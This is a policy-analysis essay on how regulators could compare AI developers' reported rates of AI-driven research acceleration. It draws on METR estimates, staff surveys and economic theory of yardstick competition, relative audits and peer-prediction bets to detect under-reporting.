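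Outsiders have since looked for other patterns in the published graph. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could suggest that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes that hard to believe, and raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump plus a moderate speed-up, to 1.63 times the old slope, also fits the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because the effect of a single jump on the trend soon fades, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead.

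### Identical speed-ups, different factors

Two developers on the same index can get different factors from identical progress if they sped up at different times. This may already have happened. After METR published its assessment, a pseudonymous blogger broke down the public Epoch index by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's trend shows a similar break, but not until late 2025. On this account, the speed-up in the industry's frontier was mainly OpenAI's.

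Suppose two developers each double their pace once, from 10 index points a year to 20, and then hold it. The early developer does this in September 2024 and the late developer in October 2025. METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, about 19 months. Applying it to both developers gives:

- **Late developer:** it spent the whole baseline at 10 points a year, so its factor is 20/10, or 2.
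- **Early developer:** it spent about 6 months of the baseline at 10 points a year and 13 months at 20, an average of 16.8. Its factor is 20/16.8, or about 1.2.

The early developer would look slow, or dishonest, next to its peer, although both doubled their pace and are now moving at the same speed. A baseline that ended before September 2024 would give both a factor of 2, but younger developers would have few models from that period. The regulator could also compare current slopes, in points per year, instead of ratios, which would show who is moving fastest now but not who has sped up.

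Reasoning models may be a weaker example of a common shock than they first appear. If a technique reaches one developer a year after another, it affects both, but its effect does not cancel out when a regulator subtracts one developer's reported figure from the other's.

nostalgebraist goes further and asks whether Anthropic's speed-up was simply the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. This would be a rival to the explanation that AI agents are speeding up research. METR partly agrees about late 2025, but attributes most of the acceleration that remained in October 2026 to AI. Its reasons are among the redacted material, as Cotra notes, so outsiders can't weigh the two explanations properly.

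Careless reporting of the baseline can completely change a result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as "a year ago". That would make the baseline November 2025, when, according to METR's analysis, the faster pace had already begun.

### Why staff estimates mislead

A METR trial in early 2025 showed how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed. Experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

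The slowdown found in METR's original trial probably no longer holds, because the tools have improved so much. METR (2026) reports on a new trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

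The trial had run into trouble because AI had become more useful. Some developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which are the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

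So the best method for checking staff estimates gets harder to use as the estimates grow. A regulator can't just subtract the 2025 error from newer estimates, because some of that error came from inexperience with AI, as Kwa points out, and Anthropic's staff now use it all day.

Even an accurate staff estimate would be hard to convert into an acceleration factor. Under the formula Kwa uses, a 12-fold researcher uplift with compute unchanged would make research about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55). Cotra estimates that sustaining twice the pace of progress requires about a tenfold uplift, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The Slack polls fit METR's factor of 2 well under Cotra's assumptions but poorly under Kwa's.

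The March survey shows the same problem. By Kwa's formula, a fourfold uplift would imply an acceleration of about 2.1 times, yet a month later Anthropic described its acceleration as well short of a doubling. Either the staff estimate was too high or the formula exaggerates what researchers' time contributes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives reason to doubt the estimate. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI help but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post's author considers this very unlikely.

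If staff at every developer exaggerated by the same proportion, a comparison could still rank the developers correctly, but they would have to ask similar people similar questions. OpenAI's September publication contains no staff estimate, and Anthropic has moved from a survey to emoji votes. The framing of questions also matters, and METR advised Anthropic to change its framing after reviewing the company's February survey. A shared questionnaire would be an easy improvement, and outside researchers could design it, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

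### Routes to a common unit

Chan and colleagues propose a set of metrics that any developer could track, and warn that none of them is enough alone. Two metrics appear both among those that they consider fairly straightforward for companies and among those that they think suit confidential reporting to governments:

- **Compute distribution** is how a company divides its computing power among different uses.
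- **Capital share** is the part of AI research spending that goes to capital, mostly compute, as opposed to people's labour.

A regulator could define both in units that are comparable across developers, and accountants could check the spending. But neither measures the pace of progress. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on researchers, for a capital share of 80%. If it buys another $2 billion of compute, the share rises to 83%, even if its researchers use AI as before. Capital share would be more useful alongside headcount, which Chan and colleagues also consider straightforward to track.

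Researchers' time is another promising unit, because an hour is an hour at every company. It would also make existing figures easier to interpret. Kwa's model shows that an eightfold rise in code output could mean that AI makes coding 23 times faster while people spend only 17% of their time on it, or 5.7 times faster while they spend 70% of their time on it. Time-tracking data would help to tell these cases apart. (Researcher uplift barely differs between them, at 2.75 and 2.86, so code output may be a better basis for estimating uplift than coding speed.)

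Epoch AI has produced a taxonomy of research work that would let developers report by type of task. It divides AI research into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on and where to put resources.
2. Design ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, evaluations and hardware.
5. Analyse experiments and models.
6. Communicate findings and decisions.

OpenAI has already used the taxonomy to sort the tokens, or pieces of text, that its coding agents produce. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January, and technical help and run monitoring have since grown notably. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of the total. If Anthropic and Google sorted their agents' work the same way, a regulator could see whether one developer had automated a phase that the others had not.

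Tokens are an awkward unit for this, however. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code would have filled thousands of lines. A low share of tokens for planning could therefore mean that people still make the decisions, or only that decisions are short. Hours of human work in each phase would be more informative, but developers would have to agree on how to count tasks that an agent and a person share.

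These metrics all measure inputs to research. In a July 2026 note on measuring AI agents, METR (2026) contrasts them with measures of research output, such as the Epoch index. Output measures are closer to what governments care about, but they lag because nobody can observe a capability until a developer has built it into a model. A second problem is that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

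The date of a report also affects the comparison. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. A developer that reported in December 2025 would therefore look far behind an identical one that reported in June 2026. This problem may well get worse, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

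### Which figures can be compared?

A fair comparison needs the same unit, baseline period, reporting date and rule for unreleased models. Few of the public figures come close.

| Pair of figures | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays and Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code | No | OpenAI's figure sets agents' running time against human labour in one month. Anthropic's is growth in code output since 2024. |
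| OpenAI's task success and Anthropic's 76% on its hardest tasks | No | The companies use different tasks and grade difficulty differently. |
| Anthropic's staff estimates of 4-fold in March and 12-fold in October | Barely | The direction is informative, but a survey median and an average of emoji votes are different measures. |
| AI's share of code at Google (50%) and at Anthropic (more than 80%) | Roughly | Both are shares of code, but Google's figure covers the whole company. |
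| Anthropic's factor of 1.9 on its own models and 1.4 with all developers' models | Yes, as a test of method | Both estimate acceleration on a capabilities index, and the gap shows how much the choice of models matters. |
| The recent slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models on the Epoch index | Yes, with care | The unit is the same and neither company has to report anything, but unreleased models are missing and tuning to benchmarks may distort the scores. |
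| Acceleration factors calculated from those slopes | Only with a shared baseline from before mid-2024 | The two companies appear to have sped up about a year apart. |

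## How much does one developer's report reveal about another's?

Suppose every developer reported its acceleration factor in the same unit, over the same baseline and on the same date. How much a regulator could learn about one developer from the others' reports would then depend mainly on how closely their true factors move together. The number of developers would matter much less. Comparing the reports would still not reveal how fast the whole industry is accelerating, which is what governments most want to know.

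### The parts of a report

Economists often split a firm's circumstances into a part it shares with its industry and a part specific to the firm. Auriol and Laffont (1992), in *Regulation by Duopoly*, used this structure to study when a regulator should want two suppliers instead of one. A second supplier duplicates fixed costs, but among other benefits, it lets the regulator use each firm as a yardstick for the other.

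Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, applies the structure to hospitals. Every hospital has access to the same operating techniques, but local wages differ. A hospital's productivity is α*m* + (1 − α)*ε*, where *m* is the part shared across the industry, *ε* is the hospital's own part, and α is the weight on the shared part.

In that model, a single peer is very informative because *m* has only two possible values and the resulting ranges of productivity don't overlap. Suppose AI worked the same way, so that either the industry has not sped up and every true factor is between 1 and 2, or it has and every true factor is between 2 and 3. One trustworthy figure of 2.4 would then prove that a developer reporting 1.5 was wrong.

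Real factors are unlikely to fall into two neat ranges, so a peer's figure will usually shift the odds without proving anything. As before, a developer's true factor is *c* + *f*, the common part plus the part due to its own circumstances. Its report is

*c* + *f* + *s* + *e*

Here *s* is bias, which now includes honest mistakes in method as well as deliberate shading, and *e* is random error, which would change if the developer measured again.

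### When a peer's result is worth using

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the condition under which extra information improves a contract between an employer and a worker whose effort the employer can't see. Holmström (2016), in the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, calls this the informativeness principle. An additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the worker did that the first signal doesn't.

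Suppose, for example, that a householder's locks affect whether a burglar gets in, but not how much the burglar takes. A break-in is then evidence about the locks, but the size of the loss gives the insurer no further evidence about them. The best policy therefore makes the householder pay a fixed amount after any break-in and covers the rest of the loss.

One worker's result helps in judging another's effort only by revealing outside factors that affected both. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) therefore concluded that judging workers against one another is useful only as a way to extract information.

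For automation reports, the hidden conduct is shading. A report of 1.3 could mean that the developer is shading, that the whole industry is slow, or that the developer has had bad luck. Its peers' reports help the regulator judge whether the industry is slow. If the developers' true factors were unrelated, even accurate peer reports would not help with this. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of the theory, likewise finds that an employer gains nothing by tying one worker's pay to another's results when the workers' results are uncorrelated.

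Negative correlation is informative too. If the supply of chips is fixed for a year, a developer that buys more leaves fewer for its rivals. A high factor at one developer would then be a reason to expect a *lower* factor at another.

### The share that peers explain

Let *r* now stand for the correlation between any two developers' true factors, rather than for a report. It is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. In this model *r* is also the share of the variance in each factor that comes from *c*. If all *n* developers are equally correlated with one another, the other *n* − 1 explain this share of the variance in one developer's factor:

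(*n* − 1)*r*² / (1 + (*n* − 2)*r*)

The formula is a special case of multiple regression. The textbook chapter *Multiple correlation and multiple regression* gives the general rule, which is to multiply each predictor's weight by its correlation with the outcome and add the results to get the share explained. Here each peer's weight is *r*/(1 + (*n* − 2)*r*). With three developers and *r* = 0.6, each of the two peers has a weight of 0.375 and contributes 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.225, for a total of 0.45. One peer alone would explain 0.36. The second adds only 0.09 because most of what it reveals about *c* is already known from the first.

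| Correlation | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Adding more developers helps only up to a limit. The peers' average is *c* plus the average of their own circumstances, which shrinks towards zero as the number of peers grows. With unlimited peers, the regulator would know *c* exactly, but *c* accounts for only a share *r* of the variance, and the regulator cannot learn the remaining developer's own circumstances from its peers. The regulator therefore learns more from a single peer at a correlation of 0.9 than from unlimited peers at 0.6.

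The effect on the regulator's margin of error is smaller than these shares suggest. Suppose the regulator initially expects a developer's factor to be 2, give or take 1 (a standard deviation of 0.5). If it learns the true factors of four peers and the correlation is 0.6, the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.70. Unlimited peers would reduce it only to 0.63. Four peers at a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 0.35.

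Armstrong and Sappington show that, in theory, even slight correlation lets a regulator design payments under which honest reporting is an equilibrium, provided that firms don't mind risk and penalties can be as large as necessary. But the weaker the correlation, the larger the penalties may have to be, and no real regulator can impose unlimited ones.

The correlation *r* also affects how much of the peers' average the regulator should subtract. Subtracting all of it removes the common part but adds the peers' own luck. When *r* is below 1/*n*, or 0.2 for five developers, the regulator would predict a developer's factor better by ignoring the peers than by subtracting their full average. When *r* is 0.6, it should move its expectation about 86% of the way towards the peers' average.

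The regulator would have to estimate these weights from very little data, since four years of half-yearly reports provide only eight observations per developer. Suppose a regression on four peers' separate figures appears to explain 0.51 of the variance. The chapter's standard correction for small samples turns that into a negative number, so the apparent fit could easily be chance. If a regression on only the peers' average gave the same 0.51, the correction would lower it to 0.43. Under the model's assumptions, the regulator would lose no information about *c* by using only the average.

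### Which shocks do the developers share?

There appears to be no published estimate of *r* for AI developers. Recent events suggest the developers have a lot in common, but some are harder to classify than they look.

A chip shortage is the clearest example of a common shock. A factory closure that halved the supply of advanced chips would slow everyone who trains large models, but not equally. A developer with a long-term contract might get all its chips, while one that buys chips as needed might get almost none. The average effect would go in *c*, and each developer's departure from that average in *f*.

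Methods spread as well, through publications and rivals' products. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that AI companies were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning, which had produced major gains in capability. In September, Willison (2026) observed that coding agents had taken off at OpenAI that year, as they had almost everywhere else. Both trends probably raised the correlation between developers.

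But one developer's report can reveal much less about another's if the same change reaches them at different times. In the earlier example, two developers each double their pace once, the first in September 2024 and the second in October 2025. Even if the same technique caused both changes, the correlation between their monthly paces from 2024 to 2026 is only about 0.45, compared with 1 if they had sped up in the same month. One developer's pace therefore explains only about a fifth of the variance in the other's. A regulator could line up the two changes afterwards, but it needs to judge each report on arrival, without knowing which developers have yet to catch up.

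Saturated benchmarks affect reports without affecting true progress. If every leading model scores 96% on a test, the next generation can gain at most four points, however much better it is. Reports based on that test would show a slowdown across the industry. This bias is shared, so it belongs in *s*, not *c*. It also makes the reports move together more closely, so a regulator that estimated *r* from them could overestimate it. Random error in the reports has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate.

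OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was a firm-specific shock, and the details OpenAI has published show how hard the size of that shock is to judge. After the July shutdown, computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On August 7, early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led to a second set of restrictions. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total in those workloads fell by only about 2%.

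An outsider who heard only about the August restrictions might have excused a much larger drop in progress than they caused. The regulator can at least check whether an excuse is big enough. If OpenAI had made no progress at all for two weeks of a half-year reporting period, and its factor would otherwise have been 2, the factor would have fallen to about 1.85. The pause alone could not explain a report of 1.3. (It could do more damage if the factor counted only released models and the delay pushed a major release into the next period.)

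A firm-specific shock can also become a common one. If a government had responded by imposing OpenAI's restrictions on every developer, the effect would have moved from *f* to *c*, and comparing developers would no longer have revealed it.

### Honest outliers

Because developers have shocks of their own, some honest reports will differ widely from the rest. Suppose five developers, with a correlation of 0.6 and the same initial margin of error as before, all report their true factors exactly. Each has about a 1 in 20 chance of reporting a figure more than 0.7 away from what its peers' figures predict. In about one round of reports in five, at least one honest developer will differ from its prediction by that much.

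Reporting error makes this much more common. Suppose half the variance in reports is random error. Four peers' reports then explain only 0.38 of the variance in a developer's true factor, down from 0.51. Extra developers are more useful here because their errors average out. But the report the regulator is judging also contains error, so the peers explain only 0.19 of its variance. An honest report now has more than a 1 in 4 chance of being at least 0.7 away from the prediction, and most rounds will contain at least one such report.

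The regulator's level of suspicion should also depend on how common under-reporting is. Suppose that one developer in ten under-reports by 0.7, and that a developer whose peers are all honest reports 0.7 less than its peers' figures predict. The chance that this developer is under-reporting is about 45% if reports contain no random error, but about 17% if half the variance is error, which is not far above the 10% the regulator would have assumed before reading the report. Better measurement would therefore protect honest developers from suspicion as well as expose dishonest ones.

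### What comparison cannot measure

A water regulator can discard the part common to all firms as noise, but in AI the common part is the industry's acceleration. If five developers each report one number, the regulator can convert those numbers into the group's average and four independent gaps between developers. Comparison uses only the gaps, so it can't detect an equal speedup by all five developers, which raises the average but leaves the gaps unchanged.

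The average of the developers' reports isn't a reliable measure of acceleration, because it includes any bias they share. Suppose five developers all have a true acceleration factor of 3 and all report 2. Each report matches the average of the other four. The regulator would see the same five numbers if the true factor were 2 and everyone were honest. Adding more developers with the same bias wouldn't reveal it.

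If one of the five reported its true factor of 3, its figure would be one point above the others, and a regulator that investigated outliers would investigate the only honest developer.

Following the average over time helps only if the bias stays constant. If the developers always under-report by 1, a rise in their average from 2 to 2.5 shows that true progress has sped up by half a point. But they could hide the same rise by under-reporting by a little more each year, and the rise could also fail to show up if a benchmark gradually saturated.

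A higher correlation makes this limitation worse even as it makes individual reports easier to judge. At a correlation of 0.9, four peers explain 88% of the variance in a developer's true factor, so a lone under-reporter has little room to hide. But 90% of the variance is then common to the whole industry, and the gaps between developers reveal nothing about it. (High correlation may also affect how easily developers can collude.)

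An employer with the same problem can sometimes still reward effort by ranking workers against each other, without knowing how good either performance was. Fleckinger and colleagues consider a contest between two workers whose employer sometimes mistakes two poor performances for two good ones. Suppose a worker performs well 80% of the time with effort and 40% without it. A worker who slacks off against a hard-working rival then wins the contest 30% of the time. Common shocks and the employer's mistakes don't affect that chance, because they don't change the ranking. This is enough for an employer who only needs to motivate people, but a government deciding whether AI progress has doubled needs to know the level of performance, which a ranking doesn't show.

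### How chemists handle shared bias

Analytical chemists have long faced this problem in proficiency tests, where an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their measurements. Thompson, in *On matrix reference materials characterised by proficiency test*, breaks each result into the true value, a bias common to all the laboratories, a bias unique to one laboratory, and random variation. Averaging many results removes most of the last two but not the common bias, and comparing the laboratories with one another cannot show how large that bias is.

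Thompson nevertheless thinks that a clear consensus is usually close to the truth if laboratories have worked to remove known biases. Agreement is most reassuring when the methods are based on different physical principles, because such methods are unlikely to share a fault. Thompson and colleagues (2006) report in the *Harmonized Protocol for proficiency testing* that consensus values have usually been very close to reliable reference values in practice.

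AI developers would give a regulator much less reason for confidence than chemists measuring lead in wine. Developers could all benefit from reporting too little acceleration, whereas chemists have no obvious common interest in finding too little lead. The laboratories also measure identical material, so any disagreement between them is error, but developers' reports may differ because their true acceleration factors do.

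Group size is another problem. The protocol warns that with fewer than about 15 participants, the consensus is undesirably uncertain. It recommends unqualified scores only when the squared uncertainty of the consensus is at most a tenth of the square of the organiser's acceptable spread. If four developers' reports varied by exactly that spread, the squared uncertainty of their average would be a quarter of its square, so the scores would be provisional at best. The protocol also warns that when most participants are biased, those who are right can get extreme scores. It describes undetected bias across a whole group as rare, except in small groups that all use the same method.

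Thompson notes that once a single procedure has displaced all the others, nobody can test its remaining bias. This would happen with frontier developers if a regulator made them all measure acceleration in one way. The regulator needs a common method to compare developers, but that method would also make a shared error harder to find. It could reduce the problem by asking each developer for a second estimate by a different method. Perhaps one estimate could be based on benchmark scores and the other on how much computing power the developer now needs to match an older model.

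### What an external anchor adds

A regulator can correct for shared bias with an external anchor, a measure of the same quantity that doesn't depend on the developers' own reports. In the example of five developers reporting 2, suppose an outside investigator establishes that one developer's true factor is 3, so its report is 1 too low. If the regulator also has good reason to think that all five share the same bias, it can add 1 to every report, while still relying on the reports for the differences between developers.

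Even an imprecise outside investigation of one developer can reduce the regulator's uncertainty more than any number of additional reports. Suppose the regulator thinks the shared bias is probably small but could plausibly be as large as 1 in either direction. Its estimate of the developers' average true factor then has a margin of about 1, which more reports can't narrow. If an outside investigation of one developer has a margin of 0.8, roughly as wide as METR's for Anthropic, combining it with the reports and weighting each source by its precision reduces the margin to about 0.6.

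Anchors have errors too, as METR's two estimates for Anthropic (1.9 and 1.4) illustrate. If METR investigated all five developers in the same way, errors specific to each investigation would partly cancel out, but any flaw in the shared method would remain. Two anchors with different weaknesses would be better than two of the same kind. For example, an investigation inside a company can cover the unreleased models that a public index misses, but it depends on the access the developer allows.

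Chemists sometimes create an anchor by adding a known amount of a substance to a clean sample. A regulator could similarly send every developer the same invented research history, containing benchmark scores, model dates and computing budgets, with a true factor of 3 built in. If all of them calculated 2, their method would be at fault. The test would be cheap and reveal nothing about anyone's real research, but it would not catch a developer that applied a sound method to selectively chosen data.

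Anchoring one developer and correcting the rest also works only if that developer is typical of the group. If it knew investigators were coming, it might report accurately while the others kept under-reporting. The investigators would find no bias, and the regulator would wrongly leave the other four figures uncorrected.

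## Can comparison give a developer a reason to report truthfully?

A developer that knows the regulator will compare its report with others may change what it reports. The regulator could use this to encourage honesty by inspecting developers whose reports differ from the rest, by making each developer bet on what the others will report, or by paying for reports that help predict other reports. Each method can make honesty a developer's best choice as long as it expects the others to be honest. But if the others all under-report, comparison alone gives it no reason to report truthfully and may even reward it for under-reporting too.

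### Inspecting the firms that stand out

Under a relative audit rule, a firm is more likely to be inspected the further its report is from its peers' reports. This is attractive mainly because inspectors are scarce. In *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs*, Oestreich (2012) gives the example of Ontario's environment ministry, which could inspect about 5,000 of its 125,000 facilities a year, or 4%. If admitting to some pollution costs a firm $10,000 in lost goodwill, and the penalty for hiding it is $100,000, then hiding it costs only $4,000 on average, so a firm that cares only about money will hide it.

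Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee (2011) developed two rules for choosing which firms to inspect by comparing their reports, and tested them in the laboratory in *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms*. A conference summary of the project, *Environmental compliance through endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, McKee and Vossler, 2009), calls them the tournament and the yardstick. In the tournament, the regulator ranks firms by their reports, adjusted for its imperfect information about each firm, and inspects the lowest. Under the yardstick, a firm's chance of inspection depends on the gap between its report and the average of the others' reports.

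In theory, both rules produce more disclosure than random inspection. They can work even when inspections are too rare for random ones to have any effect, because a firm that reports much less than its peers can be almost sure of being inspected. The experiments varied the chance of an audit, the cost of disclosing emissions and the penalty for hiding them. Audits were perfectly accurate in some sessions and had random error or bias in others. As predicted, participants disclosed more under the relative rules than under random audits.

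*Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014; final version 2016) tested a tournament on 120 students at Purdue University. The students played in groups of five for 25 rounds. In each round, a student chose an output of up to 40 units, reported an amount, and paid 0.70 for each unit reported. A computer then inspected two of the five. A student caught hiding *x* units paid 0.70 for each hidden unit, plus a penalty of *x*²/40.

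When the computer picked students at random, each had a 40% chance of inspection. Hiding one more unit saved 0.70 for certain and raised the possible fine by 0.70 + *x*/20, where *x* is the number of hidden units. At 21 hidden units, 40% of that increase equals the 0.70 saved, so a student who cared only about money would stop there.

In the tournament, the computer estimated each student's output with a random error of up to 17 units either way. It inspected the two students whose estimates exceeded their reports by the most, so hiding one more unit also raised the chance of inspection by about 3 percentage points (1/34). An inspection exposed everything the student had hidden. This extra risk lowered the best amount to hide to about 9 units.

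Students actually hid about 15 units on average under random inspection and about 4 in the tournament. They hid more as they gained experience under random inspection, but not in the tournament. The tournament made lies smaller but not much rarer. Students still under-reported about three-quarters of the time, compared with four-fifths under random inspection. Showing students one another's photographs and inspection results made no significant difference.

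This is encouraging, but the computer had both the students' reports and an independent estimate of each student's output. The estimate was noisy but right on average. An AI regulator would need something similar, such as an estimate of each developer's acceleration from public benchmarks. So the experiment supports combining comparison with an independent estimate, but it doesn't show how well comparison works alone.

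### When the regulator has only the reports

Oestreich's own theory doesn't use the independent estimate. The regulator groups similar firms together and concentrates inspections on those that report the least. Suppose two identical firms report 3 million and 9 million litres of a pollutant, and the regulator can inspect firms with an average probability of 4%. A gentle rule might give the low reporter a 6% chance of inspection and the high reporter 2%, while an all-or-nothing rule gives them 8% and 0%.

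Both rules produce more accurate reports than random inspection, but they have opposite effects on pollution. Under the gentle rule, firms emit less because they expect to report more of their emissions and to be penalized for them by customers and investors. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a dirty firm can escape inspection by reporting slightly more than a cleaner rival, even if it hides much of what it emits, so emissions end up higher than under random inspection.

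The same could happen with AI. If a high acceleration factor triggers expensive duties, a rule that makes developers report more accurately also makes acceleration more expensive. A regulator that only wanted better information might also change the pace of research.

Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2021) tested a rule based on reports alone in *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation*, with 131 participants from a French subject pool. Participants played seven rounds in groups of three, with new partners each round. They chose an activity level between 0 and 100 and paid 2.5 for each unit they reported. Each round, the computer inspected one member of each group, who paid 3 for each unit they had hidden.

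| Condition | Actual level | Report predicted by theory | Actual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | 90 | 0 | 25 |
| Relative rule | 88 | 64 | 68 |
| Random inspection, peers' levels visible | 90 | 0 | 27 |
| Relative rule, peers' levels visible | 84 | 11 | 56 |

Under random inspection, hiding a unit cost 1 on average (a one-in-three chance of paying 3) and reporting it cost 2.5, so theory predicted that people would report nothing. They still reported more than a quarter of their activity, perhaps because many people dislike lying. The relative rule more than doubled the amount reported in both settings.

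The last row most closely resembles AI development, because developers can watch one another's releases. Its experimental result also differs most from the theoretical prediction. If companies are more coldly calculating than students, their reports might be closer to the predicted 11 than to the observed 56.

Everyone in that experiment had the same costs and benefits, so their true levels were similar. *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (2025) reports an experiment where true levels varied widely. The 200 participants in Brno, Czech Republic, received random incomes between 0 and 200 crowns and decided how much to declare. They paid 60% tax on what they declared, and if audited, they lost everything they had hidden. In one version, a participant's chance of an audit was 40%, minus 0.4 percentage points for each crown they declared above the average declaration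 of the other four in their group.

Theory predicts that everyone declares half their income under this rule. A participant with 200 crowns would declare 100 and hide 100. If the others declared 50 on average, this participant would face only a 20% chance of an audit. A participant with 20 crowns would declare 10, hide 10, and face a 56% chance.

People declared more than under random audits, but the rule audited poor participants more often than rich ones, and the rise in total revenue was not statistically significant. In another version, where the rule also used information about true income, compliance rose further, the rich faced more audits than the poor, and revenue increased.

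In AI, the rich taxpayer corresponds to a developer whose research has sped up much more than its rivals'. This is the developer that a government most needs to know about, but it can hide much of its acceleration and still report an above-average figure. A rule based only on reports would therefore send inspectors to other developers.

### A worked example

Suppose five developers each have a true acceleration factor of 2.0. Lower reports bring lighter duties, so a developer gains 1 for each 0.1 it under-reports. A developer caught under-reporting pays a fine of 20. The regulator always audits a developer whose report is more than 0.1 below the average of the others, and audits any other developer with a 10% chance. For now, assume that audits always reveal the true factor and that 1.0 is the lowest report the regulator accepts.

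The table shows what a developer can expect to gain, after any fine, from each possible report.

| Its report | If the others report 2.0 | If the others report 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| 1.8 | 2 − 20 = −18 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 1.5 | 5 − 20 = −15 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 1.0 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

If the others report honestly, a developer does best by reporting honestly too. Even underreporting by 0.1, which is too little to guarantee an audit, gains the developer 1 but brings an expected fine of 2 (a 10% chance of a fine of 20). Honesty is therefore stable, because no developer wants to be the first to depart from it.

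If the others all report 1.0, a developer does best to report 1.0 too. It gains 10 and faces only a 10% chance of an audit, so its expected gain is 8, which it would give up for no benefit by reporting honestly. Everyone reporting 1.0 is therefore also stable, but only because the regulator accepts nothing lower. Otherwise a developer could report 0.9, which is still within 0.1 of the others, and raise its expected gain to 9.

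Without the comparison, every developer would face a 10% chance of an audit whatever it reported, so the only stable outcome would be the bad one, in which they all report 1.0. The relative rule adds a stable honest outcome but doesn't guarantee it. The regulator could rule out the bad outcome by raising the audit probability from 10% to above 50%, or by raising the fine above 100, but either change would make developers report honestly even without the comparison.

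The honest outcome is also fragile. Once the others' average falls below 1.9, a developer does better by undercutting that average by 0.1 than by reporting honestly. Suppose one reckless developer reports 1.0 whatever the others do. The other four each have a yardstick of 1.75 and can gain 1.5 by reporting 1.65. If they all do so, the yardstick drops again, and reports fall towards 1.0.

The regulator can prevent this slide because the reckless developer is certain to be audited. If the regulator announces in advance that it will replace any audited report with the audit's finding before calculating the averages, the other four know that their yardstick will be 2.0.

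When developers' true factors differ, a faster developer can gain by underreporting, and slower developers can attract audits even if they report honestly. If one developer's true factor is 3.0 and the others honestly report 2.0, it can report 1.9, gain 11 and expect to pay only 2. With the standard deviation of 0.5 and correlation of 0.6 used in the previous section's examples, an honest developer would be more than 0.1 below its peers' average nearly 40% of the time. The regulator would have to audit about two of the five developers in every round, though it would fine none of them.

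### Betting on what the others report

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 how to extract private information without inspections. They studied auctions in which one bidder's valuation gives information about the others'. The seller attaches a bet to each bid, and the bet pays or loses money depending on what the other bidders report. On average, an honest bidder breaks even on the bet and a liar loses money.

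Here is a simple version for two developers. Each has a true factor of 1 or 2, with equal chances, and the two factors match 80% of the time. As before, a developer whose true factor is 2 gains 10 by reporting 1. The regulator attaches a bet to every report of 1. The developer receives 4 if the other also reports 1, and pays 16 if the other reports 2. If the other developer is honest:

- A developer whose true factor really is 1 expects to break even: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0.
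- A developer whose true factor is 2 expects to lose 12: 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 16 = −12. That is more than the 10 it gains by lying.

A developer that has sped up knows that its rival probably has too, so if it lies, it knows it will probably lose the bet.

The stakes must rise as the correlation falls. If the factors match only 55% of the time, the bet must pay 54 for a win and take 66 for a loss to have the same effect. In general, for a liar to lose 12 on average, the penalty must be 12*q*/(2*q* − 1), where *q* is the chance of a match. This penalty grows without limit as *q* approaches one half.

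A legislature may cap penalties, and a company can't pay more than it has. If the largest possible penalty is 20, the bet can offset a gain of 10 only if the factors match at least two-thirds of the time.

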